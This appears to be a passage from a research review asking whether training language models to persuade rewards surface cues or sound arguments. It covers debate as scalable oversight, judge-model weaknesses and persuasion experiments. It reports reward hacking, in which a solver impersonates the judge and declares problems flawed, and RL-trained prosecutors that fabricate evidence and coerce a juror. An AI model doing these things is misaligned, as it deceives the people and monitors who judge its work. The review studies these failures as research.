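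The strategy families rose in the reverse of the order we would expect if surface cues were easier to find. In the plotted run, the rationality strategies improved fastest and led for most of the tournament, and deception overtook them only in the last two generations. In a published example, deception strategies began as instructions such as "You lie" and "You invent data", and grew into long instructions to pose as the leading authority and to stress that experts overwhelmingly agree. Someone who had not read the story could follow these instructions.

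A crossover in the last two generations of one run is slight evidence, and the rationality family also includes surface cues. Two of its original instructions were to use data and to use statistics, and a judge that can't see the story can't tell real figures from invented ones. The experiment also meets the first condition by design, because the debaters have the relevant facts in front of them, which they would not have on Mill Road.

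### Does success with new receivers show better arguments?

A model that has learned the weaknesses of one receiver should do worse with others. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Zirui Cheng and Jiaxuan You tested their small Llama model for this. They trained it on about 2,700 claims against a single receiver, then tested it on two others. The table gives the average shift towards the claim over three rounds of conversation, on a scale from 1 to 7, using the better of two training methods for each receiver.

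| Receiver | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.34 | 1.67 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.80 | 0.87 |

Cheng and You infer that the model didn't simply learn to exploit the receiver it trained against. Their results support that, but the model could have learned surface cues that work on many receivers, just as such cues can work on many topics. Language models learn from overlapping collections of text and could easily share a preference for confident or precise-sounding messages. People share some of these preferences, as Sparks and Areni's scanner experiment showed for confidence. Success with a new receiver therefore rules out tricks that depend on one model's quirks, but it doesn't distinguish better arguments from widely effective cues.

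The paper's other analyses don't settle the question. Forty-five people judged the receiver's reactions in 149 conversations and found the direction of its opinion change reasonable in 77% of first rounds and 85% of third rounds. But the persuader in those conversations, and in the published samples, was DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that the researchers had not trained for the task. In an automated classification, models of all sizes relied mostly on appeals to evidence, credibility and the impact of a proposal, but a bad appeal to evidence gets the same label as a good one.

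A new receiver would be a stronger test if, unlike the training receiver, it had some protection against surface cues, such as access to the facts or to someone arguing the other side.

### What an opponent changes

Researchers have studied debate since 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for opposing answers, and a less capable judge decides between them. Each system gains by pointing out flaws in the other's argument. This makes weak arguments less likely to win, so the judge can reward good ones without finding every flaw alone.

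In an influential early study, Khan and colleagues (2024) gave debaters a text that the judge could not read and used best-of-k selection to make the debaters more persuasive. The judge's answers became more accurate. When a single model argued alone, the judge became less accurate as the model became more persuasive. However, Julian Michael points out in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the AI judge in that set-up was so credulous that it believed the lone advocate about 90% of the time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used a better-calibrated judge and trained the debating model itself. Stronger debaters again led to more accurate judgments, and debate was the only set-up tested that showed a significant improvement.

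In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve competition-style mathematics problems and tracked what it learned over a long run. Its reward was the share of votes it won from a weaker Gemini model acting as judge. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure progress. In one version only the solver addressed the judge, while in another a critic also tried to convince the judge that the solution was wrong.

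Without the critic, the solver's accuracy rose and then fell, while the judge's scores kept rising. The solver had learned to use authoritative language, declare problems flawed and insert remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. About 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of its solutions contained such impersonation. With the critic, these tricks largely disappeared and accuracy held up. It peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

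So even with no opponent, the solver became better at mathematics before surface cues did their damage. This is the clearest evidence that an optimizer can sometimes improve the substance of its answers before it exhausts the surface cues. But the task favoured this result, because skill at mathematics carries over from problem to problem, and the judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself, so it often had good reason to prefer a correct solution.

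A further experiment by Kenton and colleagues separates identifying good arguments from persuading with them. They trained a critic that had access to the correct answers. It learned to say accurately whether a solution was right, but when trained to convince the judge of the right verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was hard to sway or its feedback was noisy.

Opponents can use surface cues as well. In Kenton and colleagues' early trials, which had no word limit, the critic's replies grew longer and longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured long replies. The researchers had to cap critiques at 150 words or fewer, and they think exploiting the judge is probably the default result of debate training without such restrictions. When they weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations and added bold type and capitals. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal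 (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that debate between untrained models helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Selection among drafts gives more mixed results. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment generated many answers to each of 28 difficult questions and picked those that a weaker judge preferred. On programming problems, stronger selection made the answers more convincing but less often correct, and adding a critic reversed the loss of accuracy. On a set of visual puzzles, selection improved accuracy by about 20 percentage points without a critic. Also selecting the critic's most damaging replies made no clear difference.

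This method handles each question separately, so pooling questions did not cause the drop in accuracy on programming problems. Reinforcement learning across many questions could favour cues more strongly, and Arcadia Alignment says its method can't detect this.

All these training and selection experiments used model judges and questions with checkable answers. Most political questions don't have checkable answers. Kenton and colleagues warn that without them, it may be much harder for a judge to tell a plausible argument from a sound one.

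Human judges seem to benefit from hearing both sides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments in which 507 people chose between a true and a false statement about little-known scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. A conversation with one copy arguing for a single answer left accuracy roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved and Claude Sonnet 4 apparently got worse.

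The debaters in this study had no special training in persuasion, so the study shows what receivers can reward, not what an optimizer would learn. The debaters were familiar with the topics and the judges were not, so the study doesn't test the Mill Road case, where the persuader lacks the facts. The result for the lone advocate is more relevant to most persuasive messages, because a resident who gets a single message about Mill Road hears from nobody with a reason to question it.

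## Whether tone, confidence and specificity persuade across topics

In the calculation that favoured tone, tone had the same effect, *a*, on every topic. But if deleting "probably" makes a text more persuasive on one topic and less persuasive on another, an optimizer gains little from learning to delete it everywhere. Experiments can test how consistent each cue's effect is across topics, and the results differ for tone, confidence and specificity.

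### When a cue helps on some topics and hurts on others

Suppose a cue adds a different number of points on each of K topics. Let m be its average effect and τ the standard deviation of its effect between topics. Under gradient ascent, a single setting that controls the cue on every topic improves the score at a rate proportional to m². If the optimizer had a separate setting for the cue on each topic, those settings would together contribute

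(m² + τ²) / K.

A single setting of the cue for all topics can use only the cue's average effect. To use the variation between topics, the optimizer has to learn whether the cue helps on each topic, and dividing by K makes this as slow as learning a separate argument for each one.

For example, a cue that adds 3 points on 60% of 700 topics and subtracts 3 points on the rest has an average effect of 0.6 points. The single setting therefore improves the score 25 times more slowly than it would if the cue added 3 points on every topic. Separate settings would be slower still, improving the score at a rate of 9/700, or about 0.013, compared with 0.36 for the single setting. If the cue helped on exactly half of the topics, the single setting would gain nothing.

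A small but consistent effect is less of a problem, because four times as many reactions make it stand out twice as clearly from chance. More reactions don't help when a cue's effects cancel out, because they only give a more precise estimate of an average near zero.

### Thirty choices about the form of a message

O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, reanalysed 30 meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many experiments on the same question) covering 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants. Each study compared two versions of a message that differed in one respect, such as whether it used humour. The median of the meta-analyses' average effects was a correlation of 0.10 between the version people received and how much it persuaded them.

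If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, as assumed earlier, a correlation of 0.10 is worth about 5 points, ten times the half-point cue. By the rule b = a√K, separate arguments on 700 topics would have to be worth about 132 points each to compete with a 5-point cue, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. A small average effect is therefore enough to support the claim that an optimizer finds cues first, at least when it has to find arguments one topic at a time.

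The effects were not very consistent. For each design choice, O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated a 95% prediction interval, the range in which the effect of the next application is likely to fall. For 28 of the 30 choices, the interval included both positive and negative values, so the version that was better on average could easily be worse next time. The table shows some of the choices closest to tone, specificity and argument quality. The last column is estimated from the intervals, assuming normally distributed effects.

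| What differed between the messages | Average correlation | 95% prediction interval | Estimated share of uses in which it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive instead of negative political advertising | −0.01 | −0.42 to 0.41 | 48% |
| More intense language | 0.02 | −0.20 to 0.23 | 58% |
| Humour | 0.12 | −0.30 to 0.50 | 71% |
| More specific recommendation | 0.10 | −0.16 to 0.35 | 80% |
| More vivid presentation | 0.15 | −0.17 to 0.44 | 84% |
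| Stronger arguments | 0.19 | −0.08 to 0.44 | 95% |
| More evidence | 0.23 | 0.04 to 0.40 | over 99% |
| "Disrupt-then-reframe" technique | 0.29 | 0.23 to 0.35 | over 99% |

In political advertising, a positive or negative tone can make a considerable difference to a particular advertisement, but the direction of the effect varies so much that the average is almost exactly zero. The effects of intense language cancel out nearly as much. In the formula above, m² is only about 4% of m² + τ² for intense language, compared with about 87% for the amount of evidence.

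Adding evidence increases persuasion by about 12 points on average, and intense language by about 1 point. To be as easy to find as tone, a shared habit of arguing well only needs to have as large an effect, so these figures favour the view that it is as easy to find. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because more evidence isn't always better evidence. Researchers also deliberately make the strong and weak arguments they compare very different, whereas the drafts an optimizer chooses from may contain much the same evidence.

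Not all the variation comes from topics. The experiments also differed in their audiences and in how they implemented the same idea. Most used a single pair of messages, so nobody can separate the effect of the topic from that of the wording. Tone might be more reliable than the table suggests for an optimizer that writes in one style for one audience.

A reward model could also learn when a cue works and use it only then. O'Keefe and Hoeken looked for such conditions by splitting the experiments by features of the message and the audience. Even when they specified two conditions at once, 211 of 214 prediction intervals included zero. The right conditions may exist, but the ones researchers have usually recorded don't make the effects dependable.

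The most consistent technique in the review is nevertheless a trick called disrupt-then-reframe. The persuader says something momentarily confusing, such as giving a price in pennies, and then gives a reason to accept, such as "it's a bargain". Telling people that they are free to refuse was almost as consistent, and so was telling them that even a tiny contribution would help. Each technique takes a few words and fits almost any request. An optimizer scored on sales or donations could find them, as the cues-first argument predicts. But they work by getting people to agree to requests, and are less useful for changing someone's mind about an issue such as a speed limit.

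### Confidence

The best evidence that sounding certain makes language models more persuasive comes from a quiz experiment. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people answered ten two-choice questions for money. Some took the quiz alone, while others chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who was paid a bonus for persuading them. The persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. Participants chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders.

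To explain the difference, the researchers counted three kinds of words. Hedges such as "maybe" express doubt, boosters such as "deeply" strengthen a statement, and maximizers such as "absolutely" express the highest degree. They used a mediation analysis, which multiplies how much more Claude used a feature by how strongly that feature predicted compliance. Maximizers accounted for about 1.5 of Claude's 7.6 percentage points. Claude also used fewer hedges, but neither hedges nor boosters predicted compliance.

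Dropping "probably", the confidence cue in the Mill Road example, had no detectable effect here. The three kinds of words were almost unrelated in the chats. A setting called "confidence" would combine features with different effects, and an optimizer would gain from only some of them.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues put maximizers (words such as "definitely"), hedges, boosters, message length and emotional tone into one model, and only maximizers still explained a statistically significant part of Claude's lead. The estimate for length was larger, at 4.8 points, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The analysis was exploratory, and they did not randomize the number of maximizers. Messages with more maximizers may also have differed in other ways, for instance because the persuader had a clearer case to make.

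In a follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, maximizers again predicted compliance. DeepSeek used them even more than Claude did, yet it was not significantly more persuasive than people overall, which suggests that maximizers may matter little to overall persuasiveness. DeepSeek did have an advantage when arguing for wrong answers. Boosters helped it a little, though they had not helped Claude.

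*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger set of experiments on political persuasion, which found no such role for emphatic words. The AI systems persuaded people more than human persuaders did while using fewer maximizers, boosters and hedges, and adjusting for all three didn't reduce the AI's lead. Maximizers may still help persuade, because a feature that AI uses less than people do can't explain its lead even if the feature works.

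The two results may reflect a real difference between topics. Someone who doesn't know the answer to a trivia question can reasonably take certainty as a sign of knowledge. On a disputed policy, certainty is a weaker sign, because people on both sides are often certain. No experiment has tested this explanation by adding maximizers to randomly chosen messages in both settings.

Sparks and Areni did vary confidence at random, but on only one topic, the imaginary scanner. Their results for each combination of style, argument quality and reading time are below, on a scale from 1 to 7.

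| Reading time | Arguments | Confident speaker | Hesitant speaker | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Strong | 5.68 | 4.42 | 1.26 |
| 5 minutes | Weak | 3.70 | 3.04 | 0.66 |
| 20 seconds | Strong | 5.13 | 4.05 | 1.08 |
| 20 seconds | Weak | 3.63 | 3.44 | 0.19 |

The confident speaker did better in all four cases. Argument quality had a larger effect than confident style, averaging about 1.4 points against 0.8, and it mattered even to students who had only 20 seconds. Confidence seemed to add more to strong arguments than to weak ones, but the test for this was not significant, and with 13 to 15 students in each group the difference could easily be chance. If the difference is real, an optimizer gains more from a confident tone after it has improved its arguments.

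The size of the style effect is a poor guide to what a language model could gain. The hesitant speaker used 48 hedges and hesitations, about one for every twelve words of the testimonial. Few models write like this in a first draft, so an optimizer has far fewer hesitations to remove. The medium may matter too. In earlier work, Sparks, Areni and a colleague found that hesitant language reduced persuasion in audio and video recordings but not in written transcripts, although later studies found an effect in transcripts as well.

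Emotional tone is also an unreliable cue for an optimizer. According to a literature summary in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), messages from models prompted to use emotion appear less persuasive than messages that emphasize logical reasoning. But in the quiz experiment, more positive wording was associated with more compliance, although Claude didn't use it more than people did.

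### What made AI more persuasive than champion debaters

The evidence for specificity is stronger. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations, in which 6,923 people were the targets of persuasion. In the first three, participants discussed a British policy proposal by text with an AI system or a person. The researchers measured the change in participants' agreement with the proposal on a 0-to-100 scale, as Hackenburg and colleagues had in 2025. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Participants weren't told whether their partner was human.

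The human persuaders included ordinary members of the public, the winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the ten proposals, received about eight hours' pay to research them, and could win prizes of up to £1,000. AI still persuaded people more than any of these groups did, by 4.6 to 8.2 points. It led on each of the ten proposals, by 3.0 to 9.6 points, so whatever gave AI its advantage helped it on all of them.

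To find out what that was, the researchers brought back 43 of the debaters for a second experiment. The debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them argue with the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted opinion, and read what the AI would have written in their place. The researchers also created a constrained AI, which had to write messages about as long as a debater's and wait about as long before sending them. Its replies averaged 55 words and took 92 seconds, while the unconstrained AI wrote 294 words almost instantly.

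The AI led the coached debaters by 4.1 points when unconstrained but had no lead when constrained. The constraint reduced the number of fact-checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. It also lowered participants' ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned, each by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Ratings of how well the AI understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only 6 or 7 points.

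Across 13 groups of conversations, with both human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). Because this figure is based on group averages, it doesn't show that the number of claims would predict equally well whether a particular person changes their mind. The researchers had instructed all the AI systems in these groups to persuade by providing information, but Hackenburg and colleagues had found a similar link in 2025 among AI systems using various persuasion strategies.

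The constraint made the AI's replies shorter and slower as well as reducing the number of claims, so its effect may not come from claims alone. The debaters provide a useful check. Coaching led them to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies a total of between four and five. The constrained AI made more than twice as many, yet the two were equally persuasive. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims in the full set of conversations, people were, if anything, 1.4 points more persuasive than AI, although the difference could have been chance. Claims therefore seem to account for much of the unconstrained AI's lead, but the debaters were more persuasive per claim.

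The same researchers found that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words when both were in the same model. Another experiment, *Just the Facts* (2026), tried to vary the two separately in conversations about conspiracy beliefs. Telling the AI to be as short as possible while remaining persuasive cut its words by 52% but its claims by only about a third. Telling it to avoid facts cut its claims from about 26 to 7 per conversation, but that instruction also ruled out reasoning and alternative explanations, so a test that removes facts can easily remove the argument too.

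### Whether claim density is a cue or an argument

A persuader can give more facts on every topic, just as they can cite evidence on every topic, but this improves the argument only where the facts are true and relevant.

Accuracy made little difference to persuasion. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues predicted how persuasive a group of conversations was by counting only accurate claims, R² fell from 0.89 to 0.75, so the inaccurate claims had helped the prediction. Participants hardly noticed inaccuracy, since the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

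These results support the concern that an optimizer would gain as much from invented evidence as from real evidence. But they don't prove that participants ignored the content. Someone who believes an invented figure for injuries on Station Road may weigh it carefully and draw a sensible conclusion from it. The argument is bad because the figure is false, which the reader has no way of knowing.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues offer three explanations for why more claims persuade more, and say their data can't distinguish between them. Each claim may add a little to the persuasive effect. More claims may make it more likely that a person sees an argument they are receptive to. Or people may take the number of claims itself as a sign that the case is strong. Two further experiments could separate these explanations.

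| Explanation | If the extra claims are irrelevant | If the person gets only the one claim that suits them best |
|---|---|---|
| Each claim adds a little | Little gain | Much less persuasion than from many claims |
| More chances to find a receptive point | Little gain | About as much persuasion as from many claims |
| Number taken as a sign of strength | Almost as much gain as from relevant claims | Much less persuasion than from many claims |

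Only the third explanation makes claim density purely a surface cue. Under the first two, people respond to what the claims say. An optimizer should learn to keep adding good points if the first is right, and to work out which point a person will accept if the second is right. Some experiments found that personalizing messages made them little more persuasive. This is some evidence against the second explanation, although knowing someone's age and politics may not be enough to identify the argument that would persuade them.

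In an experiment that Petty and Cacioppo published in 1984, students read three or nine arguments for a university exam, either all strong or all weak. When the exam wouldn't affect them, nine arguments persuaded them more than three, even if the arguments were weak. When it would affect them, nine strong arguments persuaded them more than three, but nine weak ones persuaded them less. If both kinds of reader are common, an optimizer gains by adding strong arguments but may not gain by adding weak ones.

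Better arguments are as easy to request from a model as surface cues. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) treats argument quality as a persuasion strategy that fits in a short, general instruction to use sound, well-structured reasoning supported by evidence.

The elaboration likelihood model implies that attitudes based on cues should fade faster, so how long the effects last is some further evidence. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked 2,782 participants about the same proposals five to ten months later. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4. AI had kept about 14% of its effect and people about 5%, so there was no sign that attitudes changed by many claims were especially short-lived. But both remaining effects were small, and the percentages are too imprecise to show much about how participants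 had processed the claims.

On this evidence, claim density persuades across many topics and has some of the effects of an argument. An optimizer can find it as easily as a surface cue, because the single habit of adding more claims tends to make messages more persuasive whatever the topic. Whether the messages also become better argued depends on whether the model has good facts to add, and the persuasion metric doesn't check this. Each further claim also seems to add less persuasion than the one before.

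### Attitudes, actions and exact figures

The effect of claim density is also consistent only on some measures of persuasion. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared how several prompting strategies affected people's attitudes and actions. Giving information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the least effective way to get people to sign a petition. Across strategies, how much people said they had learned had a correlation of 0.85 with attitude change but −0.16 with behaviour, which was indistinguishable from zero.

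An optimizer scored on signatures would therefore have little reason to pack its messages with facts about the issue. Facts about what a person's contribution achieves may work better. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and had an AI or a professional fundraiser ask them to donate some of it to Save the Children. The AI, which was told to explain what individual donations achieve, raised the average donation by 21 pence over the control group, compared with 7 pence for the fundraisers. The experiment didn't vary the AI's strategy, so it can't show how much of the difference came from these facts.

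None of this evidence isolates the effect of precise numbers, such as the irrelevant 640 metres of Mill Road. A fact-checkable claim doesn't have to be precise. Even when the AI in *Just the Facts* concentrated on facts, only about half of its claims were specific statements about evidence. The meta-analyses found an advantage for specific recommendations, but there specificity means how exactly a message tells people what to do. O'Keefe and Hoeken left out an existing meta-analysis on the use of numbers because it covered fewer than ten effects. The evidence that exact figures persuade on every topic, whether or not they support the conclusion, is therefore much weaker than the evidence that making many claims does.

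### Cues that work on language models

Many optimizers learn from a language model's reactions, and models respond to some surface cues more strongly than people do. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had models try to talk other models out of correct answers to multiple-choice questions. When a persuader wrote out its reasoning before composing a message, the other model adopted the wrong answer 46.3% of the time if it saw only the message and 65.8% of the time if it also saw the reasoning.

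The researchers then replaced the reasoning with other text. Meaningless padding of the same length produced a success rate of 62.3%, and random text produced 61.6%. Repeating the conclusion many times produced 70.9%, which was higher than the rate for the real reasoning. Text without reasoning could therefore produce most of the gain that came from showing the reasoning.

The content of the reasoning could still lower the success rate. When Zhao and colleagues inserted a different model's reasoning about the same question, success dropped to 32.4%, well below the rate with no reasoning. The receivers must have processed enough of the text for it to make the message less persuasive. But this doesn't show that they could recognize a good argument, because the other model's reasoning may have supported a different answer and so contradicted the message. An optimizer facing such receivers has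 to avoid contradicting itself, but otherwise it can gain as much from length and repetition as from sound reasons.

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, separated the manner of a challenge from its reasoning more clearly. They asked eight models questions about medicine, logic, everyday knowledge and other subjects, and then challenged each model's answer with one from another model. A formal challenge that gave only the other answer changed the model's answer 24.1% of the time. Adding part of the reasoning raised this to 43.3%, and adding all of it raised it to 56.1%. But the casual remark "The answer should be C", with no reasons, changed the model's answer 84.5% of the time.

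Casual phrasing thus had an effect of about 60 percentage points, and full reasoning about 32. The remark also beat the fully reasoned challenge with all eight models, from three companies. Less assertive remarks were less dependable. "Are you sure? I think the answer is C" did better than full reasoning with some models and worse with others. Small wording changes could also matter, since the formal challenges included a request to weigh the new answer against the model's earlier analysis.

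The quality of reasoning had some influence. Kim and Khashabi had another model score both sides' arguments out of 25 in a sample of 319 fully reasoned challenges. Successful challenges scored an average of 0.9 points higher than the original argument, and failed ones 2.6 points lower. Models also changed wrong answers more often than right ones. The difference was 21 percentage points for full reasoning but only 17 for the casual remark, even though the remark changed many more answers overall.

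These figures suggest another way to read the results with new receivers in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*. That study trained its persuader against a Llama model, and the three Llama models tested by Kim and Khashabi gave in to the bare assertion between 93% and 98% of the time. Models from OpenAI and DeepSeek also gave in, but less often. A persuader could therefore learn blunt assertion from one receiver and succeed with several others without improving its arguments.

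How an argument is presented affects how much an optimizer can exploit. When Kim and Khashabi showed a model both answers side by side and asked it to choose, it switched 43.6% of the time, compared with 56.1% when the same reasoning came from a user in conversation. It also distinguished better between its own right and wrong answers. So part of the weakness comes from models' tendency to defer to users, and an optimizer would gain less from that tendency if training presented the persuader's message as one of two options.

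## What changes in language models trained to persuade

Comparing the same model before and after persuasion training tests the question more directly than asking which messages persuade. It can show what the optimizer changed and, with enough measurements during training, in what order. Of the two most detailed studies, one used a reward model to choose replies for thousands of people, and the other used reinforcement learning to train small models to persuade a simulated juror.

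### Choosing the replies that people find persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues ran by far the larger of the two studies, with 76,977 participants across three experiments, 19 models and 707 British political issues. Two of the experiments tested best-of-k selection with the reward model trained on 56,283 conversations.

Sending the highest-scoring reply helped some models more than others. For two open Llama models, it added 2.32 points to an average persuasive effect of 7.3. The smaller of the two rose from about 6 points to 9, according to an earlier version of the paper by Hackenburg and colleagues. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model. Models that companies had already trained heavily gained only 0.63 points on average, with no measurable change in the first selection experiment and a gain of 0.80 points in the second.

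In the Llama models, selection also added 1.15 fact-checkable claims per conversation. Across the eight prompting strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, 1.15 claims would add 0.35 points, or about 15% of the gain from selection. The same calculation for the companies' models in the second selection experiment gives 0.1 of the 0.80 points gained. The rate comes from comparing strategies, so it may be wrong for replies written under a single strategy. But unless it is several times too low, the reward model mostly selected replies for something other than their number of claims. It may have favored a more confident tone, claims that answered the participant's own objection, or clearer reasoning, which a count of claims can't distinguish.

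Claim density explains more of the variation in persuasive effect when the comparison covers every condition in the study. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that it explains 44% across all conditions and 75% among the companies' models. The conditions include different prompts, which changed the number of claims far more than selection did. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when prompted to lead with facts and evidence, and fewer than 10 with the other prompts.

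That fact-focused prompt was also the most persuasive, with an average effect of 10.60 points. This was 27% more than the 8.34 points from a basic prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies from the psychology of persuasion, appealing to the participant's moral values and drawing out the participant's views before arguing, did worse than the basic prompt. A paragraph of instructions thus increased persuasiveness about as much as selection did for the Llama models, without any feedback from readers.

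The selection experiments compare unselected replies with replies chosen by a reward model trained on all 56,283 conversations, so they can't show what the model learned first. A reward model trained on only the first thousand conversations might have chosen different replies.

### Why accuracy fell

Selection made the Llama models more persuasive but less accurate. False claims may persuade better, or something else that makes the models persuasive may also lead them to make false claims. The table shows the effects, in percentage points, of four changes that Hackenburg and colleagues tested.

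| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting replies with the reward model (two Llama models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Imitating persuasive dialogues (two Llama models) | +0.26 (could be chance) | +4.89 |
| Telling the model to fabricate (larger Llama model) | −0.73 (could be chance) | −2.51 |
| OpenAI's newer training of GPT-4o | +3.50 | −12.53 |

Telling the model to fabricate didn't make it more persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims, so inaccuracy looks like a by-product rather than a cause of persuasion.

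However, the fabrication test doesn't show how persuasive a model would be if it invented most of its evidence. The researchers told the larger Llama model to make up evidence whenever this would persuade better than the truth, and compared it with the same model under the fact-focused prompt. The instruction reduced accuracy by only 2.51 points, so participants received much the same claims from both versions.

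The figures for GPT-4o suggest how inaccuracy could arise as a by-product. With the fact-focused prompt, 62% of the March 2025 version's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. If it made 10 claims per conversation under other prompts and 25 under this one, about 8 and 15 or 16 of them, respectively, would have been accurate, so only about half of the 15 additional claims would have been. A model that has already used the facts it knows best may continue with ones it knows less well, and the persuasion metric does not penalize this.

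Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated what someone could achieve by combining the most effective model, prompt and training. The persuasive effect rose from an average of 9.4 points to 15.9. The number of claims per conversation rose from 5.6 to 22.5, and the share that were inaccurate rose from 16% to 30%.

### Learning from successful examples

Imitation is a simpler way to train a persuader. Hackenburg and colleagues trained the Llama models to reproduce about 9,000 of the most persuasive dialogues from their first experiment, which made the models more accurate but hardly more persuasive. This is probably partly because a conversation can succeed when the participant is easy to persuade, so picking the most successful dialogues selects for persuadable people as well as persuasive replies. A reward model also learns from conversations that failed, so it has a better chance of identifying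 what makes a conversation succeed. The imitation-trained models may have become more accurate because some of the examples came from GPT-4o, which was more accurate than the smaller Llama model.

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found the opposite pattern. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters in three stages and tested each version on a separate group. A total of 835 people in the US read texts on ten divisive issues, such as whether to ban fossil fuels. The first stage trained the model on text from conspiracy websites, because it otherwise refused requests to make texts more persuasive. The second taught it to imitate persuasive arguments. The third trained it on pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which had changed readers' minds more than the other.

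Imitation increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations over the conspiracy-trained model, while learning from pairs added only 0.03, which could be due to chance. The different starting points may explain why imitation worked here. Dalmiere and colleagues began with a model that had just learned to write like conspiracy websites, so there was more for ordinary arguments to correct. Their third stage was also at a disadvantage because they chose among training settings by asking another model whether the output was coherent, which did not favour the most persuasive version.

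Training like the third stage should nonetheless help an optimizer learn about arguments, because both texts in a pair address the same claim. Its failure is little evidence that arguments are hard to find, since a better tone would also have raised the score. The experiment may also have been too insensitive to detect persuasion, because texts by GPT-4 changed attitudes no more than neutral texts did, although earlier experiments had found GPT-4 persuasive.

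### Training a prosecutor

Wen, Zhong and colleagues reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that reinforcement learning from human feedback made models more convincing to people without making them more correct. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), Wei, Desai and colleagues describe later studies which found that training on user feedback can make models more deceptive, and that this deception can spread to unrelated tasks.

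Wei and colleagues then trained models explicitly to persuade, using material from trials at London's Central Criminal Court, the Old Bailey, between 1674 and 1913. One model plays the prosecutor and receives a list of the evidence in the case. A larger model plays the juror and can't see the list. The prosecutor has three messages to persuade the juror that the defendant is guilty, and after each one the juror gives a probability of guilt. The prosecutor's reward is the total rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

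The fixed list of evidence let the researchers check whether claims were true without researching each one. Most persuasion experiments lack such a list, so when a model argues about tax policy, for example, someone has to research every claim. Here the researchers had another copy of the juror model compare the claims with the list. In a check on 30 games, human reviewers agreed with 95% of that model's verdicts on whether the prosecutor had used a forbidden strategy.

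The main experiments used two models from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues trained them for 100 steps on 1,121 cases and tested them on 100 others. Against a stubborn juror, which started at a 10% probability of guilt, training raised the average belief shift from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. Both trained models thus moved the juror to an average of 96%.

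The prosecutors improved largely by making things up. They fabricated about one claim per game before training and more than six afterwards. Wei and colleagues looked for 42 persuasion strategies and classed 11 as misaligned because these distort the facts or put improper pressure on the juror. The number of different misaligned strategies per game rose by more than 25%. Besides fabrication, the largest increases were in misrepresenting real evidence and in "belief coercion", which means telling the juror what probability or verdict to adopt.

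The smaller model had learned to invent evidence, as one theft case shows. Two men were accused of stealing a sailor's bag of clothes, which a constable had found under a bed. After the first message, the juror put the probability of guilt at 45% and complained that there was no eyewitness or confession. The prosecutor then produced a note in one defendant's handwriting: "I took the clothes. Put them under the bed. Don't tell." It also cited surveillance video from a pub, although the trial took place before 1914. Neither the note nor the video was on the evidence list, and the prosecutor's instructions required honesty.

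### Why fabrication grew more than logic

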